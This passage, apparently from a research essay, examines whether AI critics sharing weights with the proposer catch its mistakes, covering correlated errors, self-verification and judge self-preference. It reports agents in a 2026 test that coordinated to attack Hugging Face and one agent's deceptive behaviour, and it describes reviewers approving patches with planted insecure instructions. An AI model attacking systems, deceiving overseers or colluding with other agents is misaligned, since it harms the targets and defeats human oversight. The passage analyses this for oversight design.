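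This seems at odds with his suggestion that one model could simulate diverse agents. The two ideas are compatible if interests belong to the simulated characters, since different prompts could then produce critics with different interests. If the model has interests of its own, the copies would differ only superficially and would still have a reason to cooperate.

Instances of one model can cooperate on a large scale when they can communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in contact with one another joined in. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal model and so shared weights, but there is no sign that any of them was assigned to act as a critic.

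OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, so the incident supports Yudkowsky's doubts about containment. But the agents lacked most of the safeguards that Drexler recommends, since nearly all had the same weights and the same kind of task, and they had found a way to exchange messages. The incident therefore doesn't show that copies will collude without communicating, or that a more diverse group would have behaved the same way.

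METR's investigation includes an example closer to the web shop's problem. There were too many records for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to analyse them. Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. About nine tenths of the records in the main set came from the internal model, not Sol, so shared weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two models do, however, have the same developer.

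## Correlated errors without any shared interest

When GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the perspective of the agents whose records it read for METR, it may have failed to recognise the deception without being biased in their favour. Likewise, a critic with no tendency to approve patches can still fail to notice that the web shop's invoice page lacks an ownership check. If the critic tends to miss the same things that the proposer leaves out, the two roles have correlated errors, meaning their errors fall on the same tasks more often than independent errors would.

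How much correlated errors weaken a review depends on both how many errors the model makes and how unevenly they fall across tasks.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose a model has a probability p_i of making a serious mistake on task i. The same model then reviews the result in a fresh context and misses the mistake with the same probability. The two runs are separate random draws, so both fail on task i with probability p_i × p_i. The variance of p_i, which measures how much it differs between tasks, is by definition E[p_i²] − (E[p_i])², where E is the average over all tasks. The overall rate of joint failure is therefore

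E[p_i²] = (E[p_i])² + Var(p_i)

The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra cost of having some tasks harder than others. Three models that each make mistakes on 10% of tasks can therefore gain very different amounts from reviewing themselves:

| Errors | Chance of a mistake | Both roles fail | Mistakes the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | 10% on every task | 1% of tasks | 90% |
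| **Uneven** | 73% on a tenth of tasks, 3% on the rest | 5.4% of tasks | 46% |
| **Fixed** | 100% on a tenth of tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% of tasks | None |

With uneven errors, the hard tasks contribute 0.1 × 0.73², or 5.3%, and the easy ones contribute less than 0.1%. With fixed errors, the critic adds nothing. A developer who knows only that the model's error rate is 10% can't tell which of these cases applies.

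Adding critics helps only with mistakes that depend on chance. If a single objection is enough to stop a patch, using five critics instead of one would reduce joint failures from 5.4% to 1.5% for the model with uneven errors, but the model with fixed errors would still fail on 10% of tasks. Adding critics also increases false alarms. If each critic wrongly rejects 5% of sound patches at random, five together will reject 23%.

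The shop could avoid some false alarms by following the majority of its critics, but it would then miss more flaws on the hard tasks. On a task where one critic misses a flaw 73% of the time, a majority of three misses it 82% of the time. With enough critics, the vote would catch nearly every flaw on the easy tasks but miss nearly every flaw on the hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the formula for programs written by different programmers. In place of p_i, they used the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. They proved that two programs chosen at random fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input. Choosing the programmers independently doesn't make the failures independent, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

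The table also assumes that finding a flaw is exactly as hard as avoiding it. If the critic misses a flaw on task i with some other probability q_i, the rate of joint failure is

E[p_i q_i] = E[p_i] × E[q_i] + Cov(p_i, q_i)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the critic tends to do worse on the tasks where the proposer does worse. Finding a flaw is sometimes much easier than avoiding it, as seems to have been the case in *Broken by Default*. If the model with fixed errors could recognise half of its mistakes, the rate of joint failure would fall from 10% to 5%. But reviewing can be harder than writing, for example when the critic has to notice that something is missing.

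### Programmers who made the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the programs decides each output. The method should be very reliable if the teams' mistakes are unrelated. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they are, using programs written by 27 students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

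Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the common mistakes were gaps in reasoning, much like the missing ownership check. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, since the points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities.

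The students had no reason to protect one another's mistakes, and they couldn't have coordinated them without breaking the rules. In a questionnaire, they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, but Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also examines whether debugging, which makes each program more reliable, makes the programs less diverse.

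Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused critics of making inaccurate statements about what they had done.

### The same experiment with coding models

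*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 task with AI coding agents. Each of 23 models, running in one of five coding tools, attempted it in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of a million further tests, 429 made at least two programs fail, while the independence model predicted about 115.

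Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The task asks whether a circle of a given radius can contain three points. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger than necessary, for example when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared across companies and programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. No group of three failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which at least two programs failed together in each language. Voting seems to have removed the individual mistakes but left the common one wherever two of the three programs shared it.

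That experiment tried each combination of model, tool and language only once, so it can't show how much worse repeated runs of a single model would be. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues made this comparison in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), using 12 models and 224 programming problems. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed and calculated how many standard deviations this count was above the number expected if failures were independent. The average score was 2.04, where zero would mean independence.

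Pairs of programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs by different models. The gap grew to 0.78 on edge cases, which are unusual inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues also varied the prompt, asking for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or something unconventional, but programs written under different prompts failed together about as often as programs written under the same one.

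Rewording a model's instructions is unlikely to add much diversity. In votes among five programs, groups with different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups with a single model achieved 24%. These figures measure only how much voting adds. The single-model groups produced fully correct results more often, 94% of the time compared with 91% for the mixed-model groups.

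Nogueira and colleagues compared programs with each other rather than with reviews, so their results apply to a critic only to the extent that a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### One model asked thirty times

Questions with numerical answers allow a cleaner comparison between identical and different weights. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a large city. They collected 2.5 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten.

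Two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at 0.906, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ into the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from one model carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers that are only as correlated as those of different models carry about as much as 1.7. In practice, averaging the estimates of thirty instances of one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. The error would have fallen by at least 74% if the model had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question.

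The experiment also supports an assumption behind the arithmetic of joint failure. After Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted for the average error on each question and run, the answers of two instances had almost no remaining correlation. The instances behaved like separate random draws, and they failed together because the model was wrong about the same questions each time. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left this common error unchanged.

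All 15 models were small by current standards, and estimating a quantity is very different from reviewing code. Fortuna and Bertalanič also did not identify why different models shared so much error. Similar training text and the wording of the questions are possible causes. Removing the suspect questions made little difference, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

### Measuring how similar two models' mistakes are

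Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree whenever they are both right. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

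Chance agreement is the rate at which two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with four options, two such models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 90%, then κ is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative κ means less.

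CAPA treats two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas a measure that only recorded whether each model was right would count them as a match. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so a model that is 99% sure of an answer doesn't count as identical to one that barely prefers it. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

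Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

A statistical analysis separated the factors associated with this agreement on wrong answers. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Having the same architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one with architecture data. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

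The effect of accuracy may come partly from the questions. Strong models get the easy ones right, so their remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with one tempting wrong answer. Two models could then agree on that answer without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Random guessing is a much weaker baseline because it ignores how tempting each wrong answer is, so the gap between 60% and 33% probably overstates how alike the models themselves are.

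Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues had models judge whether other models' answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

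Kim and colleagues explain a judge's leniency without assuming that it is loyal to the model it judges. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. In their experiment, judges also scored models more accurate than themselves too low, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers differed. A developer who finds a critic lenient towards its own model's patches therefore can't conclude from this that the critic favours them.

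### A vote that lost to its best member

Newer models also make correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

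The vote included some weak models, the worst of which was right only 57.7% of the time, but their weakness alone can't explain the result. If 15 models with these accuracies had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test. A few questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, and one contained a contradictory answer option.

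At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models didn't all have the same gaps in their knowledge. This is more encouraging for using models as critics than for having them vote, because one well-founded objection can stop a patch even if every other reviewer approves. But the shop would have to recognise which objections were well founded. If it followed the majority, it would often overrule the model that was right.

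Models of similar ability also resembled each other more than models from the same developer did. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found no clear difference between related and unrelated models, but Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer did matter. Having the same developer is therefore only a rough guide to whether two models share blind spots.

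Models from different companies can also be very similar. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who used one as a second opinion on the other would have gained little. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. In a small exploratory comparison on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. Agreement between two companies' models can therefore make a mistake look well supported.

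### How different a different model is

A model from another company seems to provide a less independent check than another person would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It reports that the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

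Partial independence can still be valuable. Suppose two models each have a 73% chance of a mistake on a tenth of tasks and a 3% chance on the rest, and each misses flaws at the same rates when reviewing. If their hard tasks are completely different, both fail on 0.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If half of their hard tasks coincide, both fail on 3.0%. If all of them coincide, both fail on 5.4%, the same as when one model reviews itself.

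Identical weights are the extreme case because this overlap is then complete. Since (p_i − q_i)² is never negative, E[p_i q_i] can't exceed the average of E[p_i²] and E[q_i²]. So if a second model's errors are as frequent and as uneven across tasks as the first one's, using it as the critic can't produce more joint failures than self-review, and it produces fewer if the two models' error rates differ on any task.

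This holds only if reviewing is as hard as writing, and a review prompt may make reviewing easier. But a second model may have learned something that no prompt would bring out of the first model, which is the reasoning behind pipelines that mix models.

However, an independent critic can do worse than self-review if it misses too many flaws. A critic that misses 60% of flaws on every task makes errors unrelated to the proposer's, but if the proposer makes mistakes on 10% of tasks, both will fail on 6%, compared with 5.4% when a model with uneven errors reviews itself. A different critic for the invoice page must therefore also be reasonably good at finding flaws.

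## How models judge their own work

A model that reviews its own invoice page can wrongly approve it for several reasons, even if it has no interest in the outcome. It may not notice that the ownership check is missing. It may favour the patch because the code resembles code it would write. Or it may defend the patch because the conversation presents it as the model's own recent work. The shop sees the same wrong verdict in every case, so separating these effects requires experiments that vary who wrote the work, who reviews it and where it appears in the conversation.

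### How much a model gains from checking its own answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied missed errors in 37 models on nine benchmarks. One model, the solver, answers a question. In a separate run, a verifier gets the question and the answer, reasons about them in writing, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The verifier can be the same model as the solver, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family.

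Verifier gain is the improvement a developer could get by making the solver try again until the verifier accepts an answer. It equals the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a

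Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 81.8% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 21.8 points over the solver alone. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 2.8 points.

A verifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for verifier gain. When a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also 95% accurate but brings no gain. Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the results of actual retries for 144 pairings of 12 models. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had three, as expected, because the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

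Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and potentially largest when they verified answers from other families. The more accurate solvers gained no more from checking themselves than the weaker ones did. They accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Each verifier worked in a separate run, so this is unlikely to have happened because the conversation presented the answer as the verifier's own.

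Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues measured the resemblance by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. When the solver and verifier came from different model families, the gains from verification fell as the resemblance grew. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern. As with the judges that Goel and colleagues tested, the verifier may get the same questions wrong as the solver, or it may be biased toward solutions that resemble its own.

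Training models to reason widened the gap between self-verification and verification across model families. Lu and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen models before and after post-training, which included rewards for correct reasoning. On average, post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models also became considerably more useful for checking answers from other families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves.

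Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models gain little from self-verification because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which benefited more from self-verification. If this explanation is right, the first pass has already removed the mistakes that the model can recognise, and those that remain are mostly ones it would miss every time. That would also explain why strong models accept so many of their own wrong answers.

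But a phrase like "let me check" doesn't prove that the model checked anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of this apparent checking had little effect on the final answer. If that is also true of Qwen3 and DeepSeek, their checking during the first pass would have removed few mistakes, and the low gains would need another explanation.

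How much checking helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that verification brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku is easy to check even if it took a long time to solve, but checking a factual answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. Self-verification brought little gain on any of the tasks.

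The invoice page resembles both kinds. Anyone who thinks of requesting a stranger's invoice can test the page in a minute, but a critic has to know that the page needs protecting. None of Lu and colleagues' nine benchmarks involved code review, and their largest models had 72 billion weights, so a current coding model might do better or worse than these results suggest.

### When a model agrees with itself

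A model can also use a concept one way when it writes and another way when it reviews. In *Broken by Default*, for example, models recognised faults that they had failed to avoid. To measure this inconsistency, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts by getting an answer from a model, asking the model whether the answer is correct, and recording whether it agrees.

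In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. Some models rewrote the question correctly but chose a different option. In another test, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, but when asked to check the list, it said the line did not have all of them.

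A developer has some reason to prefer a consistent model, because its objections as critic would reflect the same standards it applied as proposer. But in medicine, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models also repeated more of the clinical mistakes in a physician-validated set, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a 0.1 rise in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

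That estimate depends on differences between only ten models. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made about it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also say they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to answer "yes", which would make a model look consistent on many of the tests. They measured how often models made the clinical mistakes, not how often models missed them in review.

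The finding undermines the use of a model's agreement with itself as a sign of quality. If the shop's model writes the invoice page without an ownership check and then confirms that the page is complete, it may be applying the same mistaken idea of "complete" both times. A less consistent model might reject the page, but it might also reject pages that are fine.

### Tasks and training that make self-checking useful

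Self-checking helps some models on some tasks. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gave five small models multiple-choice questions and then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False". Phalod scored this confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

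On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult questions that require reasoning as well as knowledge, Qwen-7B scored 0.886 with self-checking, compared with 0.555 for a confidence measure based on the average probability the model gave to the words of its chosen answer. That measure needs no second pass. Two other models also improved substantially with self-checking.

Self-checking worked much less well on TruthfulQA, which is designed to expose common misconceptions. Qwen-7B improved only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For another model, the wording of the review prompt determined whether self-checking helped or hurt. Adding up the log-probabilities of the words instead of averaging them often worked better than self-checking and didn't require a second pass.

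A natural explanation is that a model that has learned a misconception will choose it and then confirm it, but may catch a slip in reasoning on a second look. The proofreading experiments suggested the same distinction in people. Phalod does not claim that the two sets of questions cleanly separate these two kinds of error, and the models are much smaller than those companies use to write software.

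Training can also make a model a better critic. Chen and colleagues collected a model's own answers to mathematics problems, used an answer key to label them right or wrong, and rewarded the model only for judging them correctly. Every batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model could not succeed by approving everything. For comparison, they trained other copies only to solve the problems.

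They then tested how accurately each version judged solutions by another model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training a model to solve problems didn't reliably make it a better judge, but training it to judge did. Models trained to judge also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six sets of problems after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve, and the version trained to judge wrote only about a quarter as much text per problem.

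This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's ability to do a task fixes its ability to criticise its own work. But the improvement depended on an outside answer key to identify wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also discarded every problem on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, because such problems provide little useful training. A second run of the same model is least likely to catch the error on those problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training can help a model recognise its most persistent errors.

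### Liking familiar text

A model acting as a judge might prefer its own answer even if it can recognise a good one. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written and that self-recognition was linked to self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that stronger recognition went with stronger preference in the 2024 experiments, and that further training increased both. Many readers took this to suggest that models recognise their own work and favour it for that reason.

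Wataoka and colleagues (2024), whose work Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Self-Attribution Bias*, offered an explanation that doesn't need recognition. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of n fragments, where the model gave fragment i the probability pᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If the model gives every fragment a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each one a tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model builds its text largely from fragments to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text with lower perplexity. Such a critic would score the shop's invoice patch higher for being written in a familiar way, whoever wrote it.

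Related models also write in similar ways, so a judge's preference for its own text may extend to theirs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them. But some judges rate their own answers lower than other judges do. *UDA* (2025) found that judges' ratings of their own answers differed from other judges' ratings by −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

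A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" score, which stands for an answer's true quality, from the score that the judge gives itself. This is fairer to strong models, but averaging over good and bad answers can hide the cases that matter most. If w is the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win, r the probability that it votes for its answer when it deserves to win, and u the probability that it does so when it deserves to lose, then its average bias is

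bias = (1 − w)u − w(1 − r)

Suppose a model compares its own answers with competing ones, and its own answer is better 80% of the time. It votes for itself in 90% of those cases and in half of the cases where its answer is worse. It therefore wrongly favors itself in 10% of all cases and wrongly votes against itself in 8%, so its average bias is only two percentage points, even though it is no better than a coin toss at recognizing when its own answer is worse.

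Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore focused on cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival model's. They suspected that judges vote for their own bad answers partly because the questions are too hard for them. To test this, they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's, and had the judge vote again. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

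On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. Using the second figure as a control leaves a self-preference of 19.3 points. Most other results shrank much more with this control. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On a set of programming problems, the largest remaining preference was 10.3 points, and several models had none.

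The control even reversed the result when Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' experiments on news summaries. In one collection, GPT-4 was 22.8 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. In another, it was 17.8 points less likely. These figures are weaker evidence than the mathematics and coding results because they are based on fewer than 200 summaries and on GPT-5's judgments of which were better, whereas mathematics and coding problems have correct answers.

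Roytburg and colleagues still found self-preference in several of the larger models, and asking judges to reason in writing first did not reliably help. The other 89.6% can still do harm, because a critic that can't tell a good patch from a bad one will approve bad patches and put the shop's customers at risk, whether it wrote the patches or another model did. The control suggests that the cause is more often poor judgment than a preference for its own work.

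Most of these experiments also had the judge choose between two answers, but a critic that approves or rejects a single invoice patch has no other patch to compare it with. Self-preference would matter more if the shop collected patches from several models and asked one of those models to pick the best.

### Defending what it has just done

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more lenient when the conversation presents an action as its own. In the control condition, the model receives a patch in a user's message in a fresh context. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model writes and rates the patch in a single response. They tested ten models on tasks that included writing code and handling emails.

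GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems, and each project's own tests determined whether the patches worked. In a fresh context, GPT-5's ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition, mainly because its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of passing ones. Given a random passing patch and a random failing one, GPT-5 ranks them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, but about 11% of the time when it rates its work in the same response.

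The effect on safety judgments could be larger. In one experiment, the researchers planted instructions to do something insecure in code comments, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. Reviewers were five times more likely to approve such a patch in one of the settings that presented it as their own. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Shifts toward greater severity were five to ten times rarer.

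In the coding experiments, models were lenient mainly when they rated their own work in their own turn. A preference for familiar text does not fully explain this leniency, because the text stayed the same and only its place in the conversation changed. Placement alone does not explain it either, since Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them. Outside the coding experiments, the leniency depended less on authorship, and some models also underestimated the risk of computer actions they had not chosen.

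Merely telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the insecure patch to the reviewer, to another model or to nobody. This counts against the idea that models favour their own work, since a model that did so should rate a patch higher when told that the patch is its own. A reviewer might recognise its patch without being told, and then the label would add nothing. But in a fresh context GPT-5 separated its failing patches from its passing ones almost perfectly, so it can hardly have been very lenient toward the failing ones in particular.

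The score of 0.99 and the small gains from self-verification that Lu and colleagues found come from different tasks, models and measures, which may explain why they seem hard to reconcile. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a reviewer that gives failing patches a 7 and passing ones a 9 scores perfectly, but it will approve all of them if approval requires only a rating above 6.

Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to stand by their past choices, but they don't claim to know its cause. Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before answering did not consistently change the effect. They point out that the result looks much like collusion, with a model judging itself leniently, even though models of this kind are very unlikely to be scheming.

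Khullar and colleagues also warn that the usual way of testing a reviewer can miss the problem. If the shop tests its critic on a fixed collection of faulty patches by other programmers, the critic may do very well because it didn't write any of them. The test has to use patches that the model has just produced. Their tasks were short, so the effect could be stronger or weaker after hours of work on a real project.

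### Errors that a model corrects only for others

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a similar effect with errors the models had not made. In the simplest example, a user asks for the sum of one and one, and the answer "3" appears in the model's own message. The model ends the message without correcting the error. If the same answer appears in the user's message instead, the model explains that it is wrong.

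Tsui measured this difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in the model's turn) / (success after the same error in the user's turn)

Tsui's "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when an error is in its own output instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning training. With a blind spot that size, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message would do so 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own output. The two closed models for which Tsui reports figures, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

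These models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but did not use it. Tsui traces the failure to training data. The typical answer in common training sets for ordinary chat models contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while answers in sets for reasoning models typically contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, and training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0%. A model that has rarely seen an answer interrupted by a correction has learned to continue, so this explanation does not assume that the model wants to be right.

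Tsui found an effect with errors that the models did not write, while Khullar and colleagues found little effect in code that other models had written. The tasks may explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, so the model had to judge the patch's quality. Tsui only let the model continue, so it had to interrupt itself without being asked. A critic with a review prompt is closer to the rating task, while a proposer that could notice the missing ownership check halfway through its work is closer to Tsui's setup.

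### What comes from the weights and what from the context

Tsui's experiments also give a rough idea of how much changing the context can help. Besides planted errors, Tsui used mistakes in mathematics and factual answers that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error out of the model's turn therefore helped a great deal with planted errors, many of which the model could recognise, but much less with its own. The experiment can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the remaining mistakes or had it and failed to use it.

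This suggests that models miss errors mostly because of their weights. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, verifiers missed errors even in separate runs that shared no conversation with the answer, and Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the weights. Context still has some influence, because a prompt that names the kind of fault to look for can get the model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't.

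A model's preference for familiar text also comes from its weights, which determine the text it assigns high probability. This preference persists in a fresh context because the patch still has the familiar style. A model's tendency to defend its recent work requires both the same weights that produced the patch and the patch's presence in the model's own turn. In a fresh context, GPT-5 rated its own patches with almost perfect accuracy. This result supports Anthropic's advice to use a fresh context for code review.

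The most important result for the unity argument is that the same weights did not always produce the same leniency. If a model had a stable interest in getting its own work accepted, we would expect it to also favor that work in a fresh context, at least once it knew the work was its own. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested mostly did not do this.

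## What each kind of separation achieves

A fresh context removes most of a model's leniency toward code it has just written, but it can't make the model notice an ownership check that its weights make it likely to overlook. The web shop therefore needs to know what is wrong with its critic before it pays for a more distinct one.

Four things can go wrong when one model both writes and reviews the invoice page. The two roles may share an objective, a disposition or an error, and the critic may be lenient because the conversation presents the patch as its own work. The table lists seven ways to make the critic more distinct, starting with the one that changes it least:

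| Change to the critic | Main benefit | What remains | Main cost |
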